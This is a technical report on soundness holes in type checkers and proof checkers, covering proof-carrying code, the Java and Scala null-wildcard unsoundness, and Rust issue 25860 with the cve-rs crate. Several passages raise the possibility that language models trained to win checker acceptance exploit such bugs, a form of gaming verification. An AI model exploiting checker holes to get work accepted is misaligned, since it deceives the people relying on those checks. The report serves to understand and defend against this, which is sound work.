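# How untrusted code generators can exploit soundness bugs in type checkers and verifiers

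## What a program checker promises and how it can fail

Computers often have to run programs or rely on proofs from sources their owners have no reason to trust. A browser runs code that arrives with a web page, and an operating system may let applications install small routines in its kernel, the part with full control of the machine. Nobody reads that code first, so the receiving machine, called the host, runs a checker, which is a program that accepts or rejects code or proofs according to fixed rules. Examples include the type checker in a Java compiler and the verifier that inspects small programs, called eBPF programs, before they run inside the Linux kernel. Another is the proof kernel of a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the small part that does the final check of a mathematical proof.

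An untrusted generator is any person or program that writes code or a proof and that the host doesn't assume to be honest or competent. It may be a stranger, a careless colleague or a language model. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, calls the pairing of language models with proof checkers "a marriage made in heaven", because a conventional program can check the model's output and nobody has to trust the model. The host must then put all its trust in the checker, but checkers have bugs, some of which let through the code or proofs they were designed to stop.

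### Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code is an unusually clean form of the idea. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) tested it on packet filters, which are short routines that check whether each incoming network packet should go to an application. Packet filters run inside the operating-system kernel, where a stray memory write can do great damage, and they run so often that speed matters.

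The host first publishes a safety policy. In Necula and Lee's smallest example, the operating system keeps a table with a two-word entry for each process, made up of a tag and a data word. Code installed by a process may read both words of that process's entry, but it may write the data word only if the tag is nonzero. The host guarantees that the code starts with the address of that entry, *a*.

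The producer then writes the code and works out what has to be true for it to obey the policy. A program called a verification-condition generator does this mechanically. It goes through the instructions from last to first, adding a demand at every load (this address must be readable) and at every store (this address must be writable). For a seven-instruction program that adds one to the data word when the tag permits it, the result, slightly simplified, is this:

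for every address *a* and every state of memory, the host's promises ⇒ readable(*a* + 8) ∧ readable(*a* + 8 − 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(*a* + 8))

The expression *a* + 8 − 8 appears instead of *a* because the program reaches the tag by stepping back from the data word. The producer proves the formula and attaches the proof to the code. This proof is the certificate, the general term for the evidence a checker examines. Type annotations are also certificates, as is an automatic solver's log of its reasoning.

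Finally, the host runs the condition generator itself on the code it received, rather than relying on the producer's account of what needed proving. It then checks whether the attached proof is a proof of the resulting formula. If it is, the host runs the code at full speed with no further checks.

The second run of the generator makes tampering pointless. If somebody alters the code in transit, the formula will almost certainly change and the old proof will not match it. An altered proof is either invalid or proves something else. If somebody alters both and the check still succeeds, the new code also obeys the policy, so the host is no worse off. The host therefore needs no signature and does not have to know who wrote the code.

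This is practical only because checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. A proof is a series of steps, each an instance of some fixed rule, and the checker only has to match each step to its rule. The producer has to choose the steps. For each loop in a program, it also has to find a statement that stays true on every pass, which Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, identifies as the main difficulty. Necula and Lee's checker took about five pages of C. It needed 1 to 3 milliseconds for each packet filter, while their theorem prover needed 5 to 10 seconds to produce the proof. That ratio depends on the programs and the prover. The filters had no loops, Necula and Lee called their prover a toy, and it sometimes needed a person to supply a missing fact about arithmetic. Necula writes only that people *believe* checking is much easier. Large projects also suggest that it is. Donaldson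 cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, whose proofs of correctness run to about 165,000 lines. People spent years finding those proofs, but a machine can recheck them just by matching steps to rules.

### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

A checker is sound if every program it accepts has the promised property, and complete if it accepts every program that has the property. Neither quality is very useful alone, since a checker that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete.

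Tate's *Java is Unsound* explains that Java's designers wanted a method that asks for an Integer to get only Integers, never Strings. But a program can take an array of Strings, give it a second name under which it counts as an array of arbitrary objects, store the number 1 in it under the second name, and read that slot back under the first. The type checker accepts every line, and the program appears to have a number where it declared a String. This would be a soundness hole, a flaw that lets a checker accept something without the promised property, except that Java's designers knew about it. They wanted the flexibility, so they added a run-time check that tests every store into such an array and stops the program if the types disagree.

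The opposite error is rejecting a correct program. For example, a Java method might declare an Integer result, return 5 if one equals one, and otherwise return the String "five". It can never return a String, but Java's type checker rejects it because it checks both branches without determining which of them can run. This failure of completeness takes up a few minutes of a programmer's time.

Some failures of this second kind are unavoidable. For programs with unbounded data, most interesting questions about behaviour are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them correctly for every program. A checker that always gives an answer must therefore be wrong about some programs, and people who build checkers for safety prefer to reject good programs rather than accept bad ones. But programmers complain about rejected code, and accepting more of it takes a more complex checker. Necula and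 Lee saw this in a rival technique that inserts a run-time test before each dangerous memory access. A validator that requires every test is simple. If the compiler may omit tests it has shown to be redundant, the validator has to repeat the compiler's analysis to confirm this, which makes it larger and slower.

Size matters because of the trusted base, which is all the software and hardware that must work correctly for an acceptance to be valid. The producer's compiler and theorem prover are outside it because the host checks their output. Accounts differ on what is inside. Necula writes that the host need trust only the implementation of a simple proof-checking algorithm and the soundness of its own safety policy, but that policy includes the condition generator. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) points out that this generator ran to 23,000 lines of C in one commercial system,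 and that a bug in it would lead the host to check a proof of the wrong formula. Appel lists the generator, the logical axioms, the typing rules and the proof checker as parts that must be free of bugs.

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael, Stump and colleagues, 2002) cites a study of the first browsers that ran Java, which found about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the 23,000-line generator would contain seven or eight. This is a crude estimate, because early browsers were hurried commercial products and the study could count only the bugs that had been found. Still, it explains why Appel's group worked to get a whole trusted base under 2,700 lines.

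### Four places of failure

The rules themselves can be wrong, in which case a checker may apply them perfectly and still accept something false. In school arithmetic, *a* + 8 − 8 equals *a*. Machine words wrap round at 2⁶⁴, so Necula and Lee's rule lets a proof cancel the two eights only if *a* is a number that fits in a register. Without that condition, one could add zero to 2⁶⁴, which wraps round to give 0, then subtract zero and conclude by the rule that 0 equals 2⁶⁴. In ordinary logic, every other statement follows from a contradiction, including the statement that every address is writable. Accepting a proof of a contradiction, or proof of False, is therefore the worst thing that can happen to a proof checker. In Java, a hole in generics, the feature that lets a list declare what it contains, went unnoticed for 12 years. Tate traces it to rules that left out null, the value that stands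 for no object.

Even when a checker's rules are sound, the program that applies them can have ordinary bugs. The public file *critical-bugs.md* lists such bugs in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. In one, since fixed, different constructors (the basic forms that a value of some type can take) collided once a type had more than 256 of them, presumably because a byte has only 256 possible values.

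A correct checker can also fail because of the compiler that translated it, the runtime it depends on, or the memory it occupies. An answer on the Rocq forum, under the heading *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, explains that bugs in tactics, the procedures that search for proofs, do no harm because the proof kernel rechecks what tactics produce. But a Rocq user can corrupt the program's memory, and then "all bets are off". Java also depends on a just-in-time compiler, which turns a checked program into machine instructions as it runs. Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, the web page of Appel's project, says that this compiler, like the type system and the verifier, has to be free of bugs. Checkers depend on hardware too, and the page's list of publications includes a 2003 paper by Govindavajhala and Appel titled *Using Memory Errors to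 Attack a Virtual Machine*.

The remaining case is the specification gap, where the checker correctly accepts the wrong statement. Necula and Lee's policy for packet filters limited which memory a filter could touch and required it to finish, but put no condition on its answer. A useless filter that accepts every packet it should reject would therefore pass the check. The corresponding mistake in mathematics is to prove a theorem whose formal statement does not mean what its author thinks it means. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* tells readers to separate the question "does the theorem have a valid proof" from "what does the theorem statement mean". Better policies narrow the gap, and Appel and Felten (2001) worked on how to write richer ones and how to tell whether the host meets its own obligations.

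How a failure is classified depends on what counts as part of the checker. With Appel's faulty condition generator, the proof-checking component works correctly but receives the wrong formula. If the generator counts as part of the checker, as it must for the host, this is an implementation bug. From here on, this report covers faulty rules, faulty implementations and faulty surroundings. Specification gaps matter mainly because people mistake them for soundness holes and because they are often an easier way to get an undeserved pass.

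### Accidental and adversarial use

Most people who run a checker want a true answer, and their programs resemble other people's, so a soundness bug that only an odd combination of features triggers can go unnoticed for years. Coq's developers rate their bugs partly by how likely someone is to trigger them by accident. They rate one bug in the test for whether recursive definitions terminate "unprobable by chance"; it probably dated from version 5.10 and lasted until December 2008. Another bug "could be exploited by mistake", and a developer found it while running a separate checker on an existing library of mathematics.

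Such ratings estimate how often honest users will meet a hole, but they are nearly worthless for predicting what happens when a program's author is looking for one. Suppose that one ordinary program in a billion would trigger some flaw. After a million ordinary programs, the chance that anyone has met it is about one in a thousand, and the developers may reasonably work on something else. An attacker who finds a missing check in the checker's source and builds a program to exploit it is not drawing programs at random, so the one-in-a-billion figure does not apply. The attacker also needs to succeed only once, because a single proof of False proves every theorem and anyone can copy it. Tate answered the objection that nobody would write code like his example by saying that "soundness is a security guarantee, not a usability concern", meaning that what matters is whether someone *can* write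 it.

Lean's manual calls a proof attempt honest if it aims at a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes, and malicious if the code goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious. This makes sense as a rule for hosts, though it would be odd as a claim about what language models intend. A host that has not read a proof cannot rule out that it is malicious, and training that rewards whatever the checker accepts might lead a model to exploit a soundness bug without intending to.

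Rute (2025) worried in a December post on the Lean community's forum that AI systems would exploit quirks of Lean, even a true soundness bug, but added that this had been rare so far. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a soundness hole in the proof kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). Six days later they fixed another that Ramana Kumar had found. Maintainers of proof assistants used to treat such bugs as embarrassments, but in August OSV, a public database of security vulnerabilities, added an entry for one in Rocq's proof kernel that had already been fixed (*CVE-2026-72703*, 2026).

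This evidence doesn't settle whether capable code generators that optimise for acceptance will find soundness holes systematically or only when someone directs them to look. Hulin was looking for one, and the release note adds that a malicious program able to use his bug already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. A generator under pressure to pass may find those first, or exploit a gap in the specification, or write correct code if that is easier. A second open question is which defences hold up against a generator that does find holes systematically: smaller checkers, verified checkers, a second checker written separately, or isolation that limits the damage when the check is wrong.

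## Published proofs that Java and Scala's type rules are unsound

Java's generics contained a hole that went unnoticed for 12 years, a well-documented case of faulty rules in a widely used type checker. *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound* (Amin and Tate, 2016) gives short example programs in Java and in Scala, a language that runs on the same platform. Each program contains a method that takes a value of any type and returns it as any other type. The Java example turns the number 0 into a String without a downcast, which is an explicit instruction to the compiler to treat a value as a more specific type.

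One such program is enough to refute soundness. Amin and Tate's programs obey the written rules of their languages, so even a compiler that followed those rules perfectly would accept them, which means the fault is in the rules. OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, recorded a different problem, in which its compiler, javac, accepted a program with a type error and gave no warning because of a bug in javac itself. The Eclipse project's Java compiler rejected that program, and OpenJDK recorded a fix.

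### Subtypes, bounds and wildcards

A type checker allows an Integer wherever a program requires a Number, because every Integer is a Number. Integer is therefore called a subtype of Number, written Integer <: Number. Using a subtype's value as its supertype needs no test when the program runs, so type safety depends on the checker accepting only true subtype relations. If the checker accepted Integer <: String, it would allow programs to use numbers as text.

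Java added generics in 2004. They let a class or method leave a type open for the programmer to fill in. For example, `List<E>` is a list whose elements have type E, which could be Integer, String or something else. A class can also put a bound on its type parameter. Amin and Tate give the example of a class `Numbers<N>` that adds up its contents, so it requires N to be a subtype of Number, written `N <: Number`.

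A method that only reads numbers from a list works equally well on a list of Integers and a list of Floats. In Java, it can declare the list's type as `List<? extends Number>`, where the question mark, called a wildcard, stands for some unknown subtype of Number. A method that only adds Numbers to a list could also use a list of arbitrary objects, so it can declare the type as `List<? super Number>`, where the wildcard stands for an unknown supertype of Number.

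When a program passes a value with a wildcard in its type to a generic method, the checker gives the unknown type a name, say Z, and records its bounds. Some bounds come from the wildcard itself, as when `? extends Number` gives Z <: Number. Others come from the class declaration. The wildcard in `Numbers<?>` has no bound of its own, but the checker still infers Z <: Number because the class `Numbers` accepts only `Number` and its subtypes. This inference is safe as long as someone actually created an object, since they must have met that requirement to do so.

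### Null as false evidence

The Java example defines a class called Constrain that has no data or methods. It has two type parameters, A and B, and requires B to be a subtype of A (written B <: A). Java checks this requirement when a program creates a Constrain object, so the existence of such an object is in effect proof that B is a subtype of A.

Now take two open types T and U about which the checker knows nothing, and consider the type `Constrain<U, ? super T>`. The checker calls the wildcard Z. The bound written on the wildcard gives T <: Z, and the requirement of the class gives Z <: U. Put together:

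T <: Z <: U

A value of this type is therefore evidence that T is a subtype of U. If T is Integer and U is Number, this is true, and Z could be either of them. If T is Integer and U is String, no type fits in between, so no program can create the object. A method that requires such an object and relies on T <: U would be safe, because nobody could call it when T is not a subtype of U.

But null belongs to every class type in Java. The program declares a variable of the type above, sets it to null, and passes it along with the number to a second method, which is harmless in itself. For any type B with B <: U, the second method takes a `Constrain<U, B>` and a value of type B, and returns the value as a U. Before the checker approves the call it has to find a B that meets three requirements:

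- B must be Z, because the first argument has type `Constrain<U, Z>`.
- T <: B must hold, because the second argument is a T.
- B <: U must hold, because the method demands it.

Choosing Z for B meets all of them, since the checker has already recorded T <: Z and Z <: U. The checker therefore accepts the call, and the number comes back as a String. The second method never dereferences its Constrain argument, so passing null causes no null-pointer error. Amin and Tate explain that a value of a wildcard type should be evidence that a suitable Z exists, "but null pointers provide no such evidence".

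Java's type rules would still be unsound if programmers were forbidden to write null, because Java fills a new object's fields with null before it runs the constructor, which gives them their proper values. Another of Amin and Tate's programs never mentions null but gets the same false evidence by reading a field before the constructor has set it. In *Thoughts On "Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound" And Fuzz Testing*, O'Callahan (2017) thinks that languages without null could have the problem too. In a lazy language, which computes a value only when something needs it, a call that never finishes can have any type.

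### The Scala version

Scala programs reach the same contradiction through path-dependent types, which are types that belong to a particular value. For example, an object *g* that represents a graph can have its own vertex type, *g*.Vertex, and the checker stops a program from looking up one graph's vertex in another graph. These types can also have bounds. In Amin and Tate's example, one interface requires a type M with T <: M, and another requires M <: U, so an object with both interfaces would be evidence that T <: U. No such object exists for Integer and String, so the program again uses null in its place.

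The bug report for this hole, *soundness issue with path-dependent type on null path* (scabug, 2016), uses a type L whose lower bound is Any, the type of all values, and whose upper bound is Nothing, the type with no values. Once the checker accepts that Any <: L <: Nothing, every type counts as a subtype of every other.

Java's Z exists only while the checker handles a single method call, but a Scala program can name the impossible type wherever the value is in scope, so the contradiction can spread through the program. Amin and Tate therefore thought Scala would probably have to test such values for null at run time, with compile-time analysis removing most of the tests.

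Even that would leave other ways to use a type without producing a value that justifies its bounds. *Scaling DOT to Scala*, a 2016 post on Scala's website, lists two. One is a lazy value defined as itself. Computing it would loop forever, but a program can mention it in a type without computing it. The other is type projection, written T#A, which names a type A inside another type T and needs no value. The post reports that all of these cases, including null, lead to soundness failures.

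### Proofs about fragments of a language

By 2016 researchers had published soundness proofs for many versions of Java, but none covered the whole language, because nobody had time to formalise something that large. Each proof was about a calculus, a miniature language with a few features. The proof went through those features case by case, so it didn't cover any feature left out of the calculus.

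The most influential calculus was Featherweight Java, which kept classes and methods but dropped null. Its inventors added generics, and later groups added wildcards in two further calculi, Wild FJ and TameFJ. Each group concentrated on the soundness of its new feature, and none restored null, which seemed uninteresting. Starting the work on wildcards from an older calculus, ClassicJava, might have exposed the problem, but it would have taken more effort for no obvious benefit. Amin and Tate wrote that, 12 years after Java gained generics, no formalisation included both null and generics, let alone wildcards.

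They also claim that their result shows Wild FJ and TameFJ to be incompatible with null. Bierhoff (2022), in *Wildcards Need Witness Protection*, disagrees about TameFJ, because TameFJ accepts a wildcard only if its lower bound is already known to be a subtype of its upper bound. The type `Constrain<U, ? super T>` would therefore be illegal. Bierhoff believes TameFJ could be proved sound with null added, but he doesn't give the proof. If he is right, TameFJ's proof missed the hole more because TameFJ is stricter than Java than because it lacks null. On either account, the soundness theorem is true of TameFJ but doesn't apply to Java.

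This is why machine-checked proofs would not have helped, as Amin and Tate point out. A proof assistant can confirm that a calculus is sound, but it cannot detect that the real language has a feature the calculus lacks. That specification gap in the proof about the checker produced a soundness hole in the checker itself.

Features that are safe separately have also turned out to be unsafe together in languages other than Java and Scala. In ML, an older language, it was unsafe to combine generic types with variables that a program can overwrite. ML's designers knew of this problem from the beginning, but the modern solution took about a decade to arrive. Amin and Tate mention similar trouble in Cyclone and Eiffel.

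Geoffrey Washburn reported the hole in Scala's type rules in 2008, but the developers deferred the bug, and nobody saw that it mattered more widely. In 2013, a commenter on Scala's bug tracker called conflicting bounds "a trap to fall into in all sorts of feature interactions", but believed they were not unsound in themselves and noted that banning them would break existing code.

### Erasure and run-time casts

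The Java virtual machine (JVM), which runs compiled Java and Scala code, has no generic types, so the compiler erases them. In compiled code, a list of Integers and a list of Strings are both plain lists, and the type parameters T and U in Amin and Tate's method both become Object, the type of all objects. Wherever the source code uses a result as a more specific type, javac inserts a cast, which the JVM checks at run time.

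The number 0 therefore passes through the converting method without an error. At the line that expects a String, the JVM checks the value's type, finds an Integer, and raises a ClassCastException, which normally ends the program. Without that check, the program could treat the number as a String and read a field that isn't there, the kind of memory error attackers look for. Rust, covered in the next section, has no comparable check.

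A host that runs other people's Java programs therefore relies on the JVM for memory safety, not on javac's type checker. Trusting javac would gain the host little anyway, since a stranger can send compiled code that never went through it. Amin and Tate say their examples show no unsoundness in the JVM, though they acknowledge that the hole might indirectly cause severe problems.

The programmer loses the guarantee about where errors can occur. Because of erasure, a list declared to hold Strings can contain an Integer for a long time, until another part of the program reads the Integer as a String and crashes. An attacker might use this reliability fault to stop a service, but it does not give the attacker access to memory.

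### Repairs and what remains open

Javac 8 accepted the Java program described above. The Eclipse compiler and a preview of javac 9 rejected it because they checked the requirements in a different order, not because the unsoundness had been fixed. They started from T <: B and B <: U, which can both hold only if T is a subtype of U, and rejected the program before reaching the requirement that B is Z. The written rules allow the program, so rejecting it is a failure of completeness that happens to hide a failure of soundness. Both compilers still accepted a slightly more elaborate version. All three compilers rejected Amin and Tate's simplest program, although it too is valid Java. When Bierhoff tried the examples on Java 17, javac rejected the simplest program and still accepted the elaborate one.

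Java's developers had nearly found the problem before Amin and Tate did. In August 2014 one of them reported in OpenJDK's bug tracker that javac did not enforce the written rule on which wildcard types are legal. The developer asked whether the types that javac let through would violate the checker's assumptions at later stages. Cimadamore (2015) explained javac's practice in a mailing-list post, *Wildcard capture with self-referencing bound*. He wrote that the specification was vague and that javac had settled on "some opportunistic strategy" that other compilers later copied. For a wildcard with a lower bound, javac checks only whether *some* choice of the open types would satisfy the class's requirement. With T left open there is always such a choice, so the dangerous type passes. Amin and Tate's programs showed that it can do harm, but the OpenJDK report was still unresolved in January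 2026.

The Checker Framework, a set of additional type checkers for Java, includes a Nullness Checker that rejects some of these programs as originally written. However, two of them, including the elaborate program that Java 17 accepts, pass once somebody adds annotations marking certain values as possibly null, and they still end in a ClassCastException. The Nullness Checker looks for places where a program uses null as though it were an object. These programs never do that, because they need only the type of the null value.

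Bierhoff's repair prevents the false evidence by allowing null to have a wildcard type only if some real type, which he calls a witness, could stand in for the wildcard. For `Constrain<U, ? super T>`, the witness must be a supertype of T and a subtype of U. The checker can't find one, so it rejects the assignment of null. If T is known to be a subtype of U, the assignment is legal. Bierhoff proved that a calculus with generics, wildcards and null is sound under this rule. The calculus is again a fragment, and it leaves out assignment to existing variables, which Amin and Tate regard as important to how Java creates objects.

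Google's Error Prone, a tool that adds checks to javac, includes an analysis based on this idea, and its *UnsafeWildcard* page lists the severity as "error". The analysis protects only projects that use Error Prone. Bierhoff describes it as examining non-final fields that start out as null. The program that avoids writing null depends on a final field, which can be set only once, so his description doesn't make clear whether the analysis would catch it.

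Scala 3 removed some of the routes to unsoundness. *Dropped: General Type Projection*, in the language's reference manual, says that general type projection was unsound, at least in combination with other Scala 3 features. The language now allows T#A only when T is a concrete type. In *Proposal to remove general type projection from the language*, a thread on a Scala forum, a user shows the new compiler rejecting a projection because of its "possibly conflicting bounds". The version with a lazy value came up again in *Good old unsoundness, CCE*, which sir-wabbit (2018) reported against Scala 3's compiler and the developers marked as fixed.

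None of these changes deals with null. By 2016 Scala's developers had put off a general solution and were relying on the JVM to catch the remaining cases. Bierhoff reports a later plan to use types that record whether a value may be null, but he found no proof or detailed restrictions for it. The report that scabug filed against the older compiler was still open in May 2025. So the original fault is still in both languages' rules about a decade after a counterexample was published, partly because any complete repair must reject programs that were legal before.

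### How hard the hole is to find

Ordinary programmers almost never run into this hole. Bierhoff ran his analysis over several hundred million lines of Java at Google, about a fifth of them open source, and found no code that the hole affected. The analysis gave only one warning, which was a false alarm. The hole requires a wildcard that asserts an unproven subtype relation, though such a wildcard is not sufficient to cause it. These wildcards occurred about three times per 100 million lines of source code. Amin and Tate had suggested a cruder fix, which was to ban every lower-bounded wildcard that also inherits an upper bound. That ban would have flagged roughly one line in 90,000, and nearly all of the flagged code was safe.

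Those figures help explain why Java's developers have been in no hurry, but they measure only accidental use. Amin and Tate were looking for a hole, and they found it by studying a proof rather than by trying out programs. Amin had recently worked on a soundness proof for DOT, a calculus that captures the core of Scala, and Tate asked whether it would still hold with null. They looked for the step that fails when null is present and built their examples from it. This took expert knowledge, but it shows that an attacker can use a proof to work out where to look.

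O'Callahan argues that fuzz testing, which automatically generates large numbers of programs, could have found these programs with less effort because they are so small. Later in 2016, researchers demonstrated an automatic search that finds the Scala hole, but the hole was already known by then. It is unknown how long a search would have taken without that knowledge.

The hole is of little use to a generator that only has to get bad Java code past the compiler. Java already lets a programmer assign a number to an Object variable and then cast it to String, which javac accepts and which fails at run time in the same way. The wildcard trick would matter mainly to a host that forbids casts and treats successful compilation as proof that a program has no type confusion. The host would wrongly accept the program, although the JVM would still stop it before the confusion reached memory.

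## Long-open soundness bugs in the Rust compiler and the cve-rs demonstration

The Rust compiler, rustc, checks how long each reference in a program stays valid, then discards that information and produces machine code. If the check was wrong, the program may read or write memory it should not, and usually nothing later stops it. Rust has nothing like the casts that catch a confused type in Java at run time. Rustc has had a known hole in this check since 2015, which is still open as issue 25860 in the public bug tracker.

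### What safe Rust promises

A C program that uses memory after freeing it has undefined behaviour, meaning that the language does not define what happens next. Attackers have built many exploits on such errors. *Project Zero*, the Rust Project's roadmap for repairing the language's type system, cites studies at Microsoft and elsewhere that trace 70% of vulnerabilities to memory-safety errors.

Rust's designers wanted to rule these errors out when a program compiles, without the garbage collector that Java uses. The compiler can't check some necessary code, such as a call to a C library or a read from a hardware device at a fixed address. Programmers put that code in blocks marked `unsafe` and take responsibility for it. Everything else is, roughly speaking, safe Rust, and the promise is that it can't cause undefined behaviour. If a program corrupts its memory, the mistake should be in an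 unsafe block, either in the program or in a library it uses.

If only unsafe code can cause undefined behavior, reviewers have less to check. In *Bug still unresolved since 2015 (cve-rs)?!*, a thread on Rust's user forum, one participant points out that an audit for memory safety can skip everything except the unsafe blocks and the code they depend on. The same property suggests a simple test for code from an untrusted generator, which is to search for the word `unsafe` and rely on the compiler if it doesn't appear. That test is reliable only if the compiler is sound, and the Rust Project lists "unsafe is the only way to cause undefined behavior" as a goal it has yet to reach.

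### Lifetimes, implied bounds and variance

A reference is the address of a value that another part of the program owns, and its lifetime is the stretch of the program during which it is valid. Suppose a function creates a string and returns a reference to it. The program frees the string when the function ends, so the caller would hold the address of freed memory. Rustc detects that the reference would outlive the string and rejects the function.

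Lifetime names start with an apostrophe. The type `&'a i32` is a reference to an integer with lifetime `'a`, and the lifetime `'static` lasts for the whole run of the program. The notation `'b: 'a` means that `'b` outlives `'a`, which in Rust means it lasts at least as long as `'a`.

References can also point to other references. In the type `&'a &'b i32`, the outer reference has lifetime `'a` and the inner one has lifetime `'b`. If the inner one expired first, the outer one would lead to an address that is no longer valid, so Rust allows the type only when `'b` outlives `'a`. Programmers don't have to write this condition down. When a function has a parameter of this type, rustc takes the condition for granted in the function's body, on the grounds that no caller could pass a value of an illegal type. This is an implied bound:

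`&'a &'b i32` is a legal type ⇒ `'b: 'a`

Variance is the set of rules for when one type can stand in for another that differs only in its lifetimes. A program can use text that lasts forever wherever it needs text that lasts for a moment. For functions the direction reverses. A function that can print text with some short lifetime `'a` can certainly print text that lasts forever, so a program may use it where it needs a function that handles only `'static` text. With the subtype sign from the Java example:

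`&'static str` <: `&'a str`, and therefore `fn(&'a str)` <: `fn(&'static str)`

This reversal is called contravariance. According to *Subtyping and Variance*, a chapter of the handbook on unsafe Rust, it occurs in Rust only in function arguments, so "it really doesn't come up much in practice".

Sometimes it is unsafe either to lengthen or to shorten a lifetime. *Nested borrows and invariance* gives the example of a function that can modify a list of `'static` strings. If the function could treat it as a list of shorter-lived strings, it could add a reference to a local string, which is freed when the function returns. Rustc therefore forbids any change to the lifetimes inside a mutable reference. Java's arrays have the same problem with types, so Java checks every array store at run time.

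### The reasoning behind issue 25860

Each of these rules is reasonable when taken alone. The trouble starts when implied bounds and contravariance apply to the same function.

When a function has a parameter of type `&'a &'b i32`, rustc assumes in the function's body that `'b` outlives `'a`. The function can therefore take another reference with lifetime `'b` and return it with lifetime `'a`. This is sound as long as `'b` outlives `'a` in every call, which callers normally ensure by passing an argument whose type is legal.

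However, a program can convert the function to a different function type before calling it. Contravariance lets it replace the parameter's type with a subtype, for instance one that has `'static` where `'b` used to be. The implied bound changes with it:

- Before the conversion, `&'a &'b i32` implies `'b: 'a`.
- After the conversion, `&'a &'static i32` implies `'static: 'a`.

The second bound holds for every `'a` and does not involve `'b`, but the function's body still returns a `'b` reference as an `'a` reference. When rustc checks a call to the converted function, it tests only whether the new parameter type is legal, which it always is. The caller can therefore choose an `'a` much longer than `'b` and get back a reference marked as valid for the rest of the program, even though the value it points to is about to disappear.

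The underlying fault is that rustc doesn't record the condition as part of the function. Instead, the caller must prove it through the type of an argument, which a conversion can change. The Java hole is similar, with null in place of the conversion. Both checkers treat a fact as established by an earlier check, but a program can avoid that check.

Rust's developers have partly fixed the bug since it was first reported in May 2015. They added a check that rejected the original program, but it covered only function types written out in full, so rustc still accepted a version that left one type for it to infer. A later change blocked that version too. That change fixed the problem for function types that mention only particular lifetimes, but the bug remains for those that have to work for any lifetime.

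### What cve-rs and totally-safe-transmute demonstrate

The hole became widely known in February 2024 through *cve-rs*, a joke crate (Rust's term for a package) named after the CVE numbers that identify published vulnerabilities. According to its documentation, programmers can use it to add buffer overflows and segfaults to their programs "in a memory safe manner". A buffer overflow is an access past the end of a block of memory, and a segfault is a crash that occurs when a program tries to access memory it isn't allowed to. An early release was about 330 lines long.

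The first version, *cve-rs 0.1.0*, enabled a compiler setting that rejects unsafe code everywhere in the crate. Rustc still compiled the crate, so a careful reader would find no unsafe block in it. One wrong lifetime is enough for all its demonstrations, because once a program can keep a reference to memory it has freed, Rust's types no longer limit what it finds there.

*cve-rs introduces memory vulnerabilities in safe Rust* (2025), an entry in RustSec, a database of security advisories for Rust crates, warns that the crate "is a joke and should never be used". The entry is an informational notice of type "INFO Unsound" and records no patched version. RustSec's *totally-safe introduces memory vulnerabilities in safe Rust* (2025) gives the same classification to a second crate built on issue 25860. RustSec's *Advisories with keyword 'soundness-hole'* lists only these two entries and one for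 a third crate, totally-safe-transmute, all dated 5 May 2025.

These entries classify the crates, not the compiler. They serve as a warning against depending on cve-rs, but they don't help against a new crate that uses the same reasoning under another name, because tools that check a project's dependencies against the database match package names.

Totally-safe-transmute looks like the same trick but works differently. To transmute a value is to reinterpret its bytes as a value of another type, which in Rust normally requires unsafe code. Linux lets a program read and change its own memory through a special file, `/proc/self/mem`. RustSec's *totally-safe-transmute allows transmuting any type to any other type in safe Rust* (2025) explains that the crate opens this file and alters the number that records which of several alternatives a value holds. Rustc's type rules are not at fault, since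 safe Rust is allowed to open and write files. The hole is in the operating system's interface, which is part of the checker's surroundings.

RustSec says that the unsoundness in totally-safe-transmute "will never get fixed". A comment in the forum thread *TWiR quote of the week* explains why. If Rust had to guard against `/proc/self/mem`, it would also have to guard against a debugger that changes the program's memory, or a web request to the software that runs the virtual machine. Every function with an effect on the outside world would then have to be unsafe. That seems right for language design, though it makes the label "unsound", which the crate shares with cve-rs, rather unhelpful to a host. Denying a program access to `/proc/self/mem` stops totally-safe-transmute but not cve-rs, whose wrong lifetime doesn't depend on the operating system. Other databases don't settle the matter either.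 Fluid Attacks' *RUSTSEC-2025-0030 totally-safe-transmute* rates the crate a low-severity vulnerability, with a small effect on data integrity and none on confidentiality.

### Why the hole is still open

The Rust Project gives no official count of Rust's open soundness bugs and instead points to a tracking board. By April 2023, contributors had written tests for 11 known cases, including issue 25860, but some of those may since have been fixed and others may have been found. *Rust's next-generation trait solver* (Alden, 2026) reports 76 open bugs in March 2026, but these were bugs in a new part of the compiler, mostly compiler crashes and performance problems rather than soundness bugs.

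Most of the planned repairs depend on a replacement for rustc's trait solver. A trait is a set of functions that many types can implement, much like an interface in Java. The solver determines whether a type implements a trait and finds the implementation. For example, a list can be copied if its elements can be, so to show that a list is copyable, the solver must first show that its elements are. According to Alden, the old solver reports an error when such a chain of requirements leads back to its starting point. The new solver provisionally marks the first requirement as true and follows the chain. If it returns to that requirement with nothing else left to prove, it confirms it as true.

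Circular reasoning is sometimes valid, as with data types that refer to themselves, but allowing it in the wrong cases could create a new soundness hole. Alden reports that the developers allow it only for a few built-in traits for now, because the type system's correctness depends on this code.

The new solver will not repair issue 25860 by itself. The intended repair makes the implied bound explicit, so that the function's type applies to all lifetimes `'a` and `'b` *such that* `'b` outlives `'a`. A participant in the forum thread *Generic function failing to satisfy "any" lifetime on argument* explains that the bound stays attached when a conversion replaces one of the lifetimes. The converted function would still carry the condition `'b: 'a`, so rustc would reject a caller who chose too long an `'a`. Rustc can't yet handle conditions of this kind on types that apply to all lifetimes.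 The Rust Project plans to attempt that groundwork in 2026 and lists the repair itself under "Future".

A few of the other holes are self-contained, such as a missing check on what a closure (a small unnamed function) returns, and developers can fix those at any time. Another hole arises when the implementation that rustc generates for a type overlaps with one that a programmer has written. The Rust Project has no finished design for a fix for this hole and also lists it as "Future".

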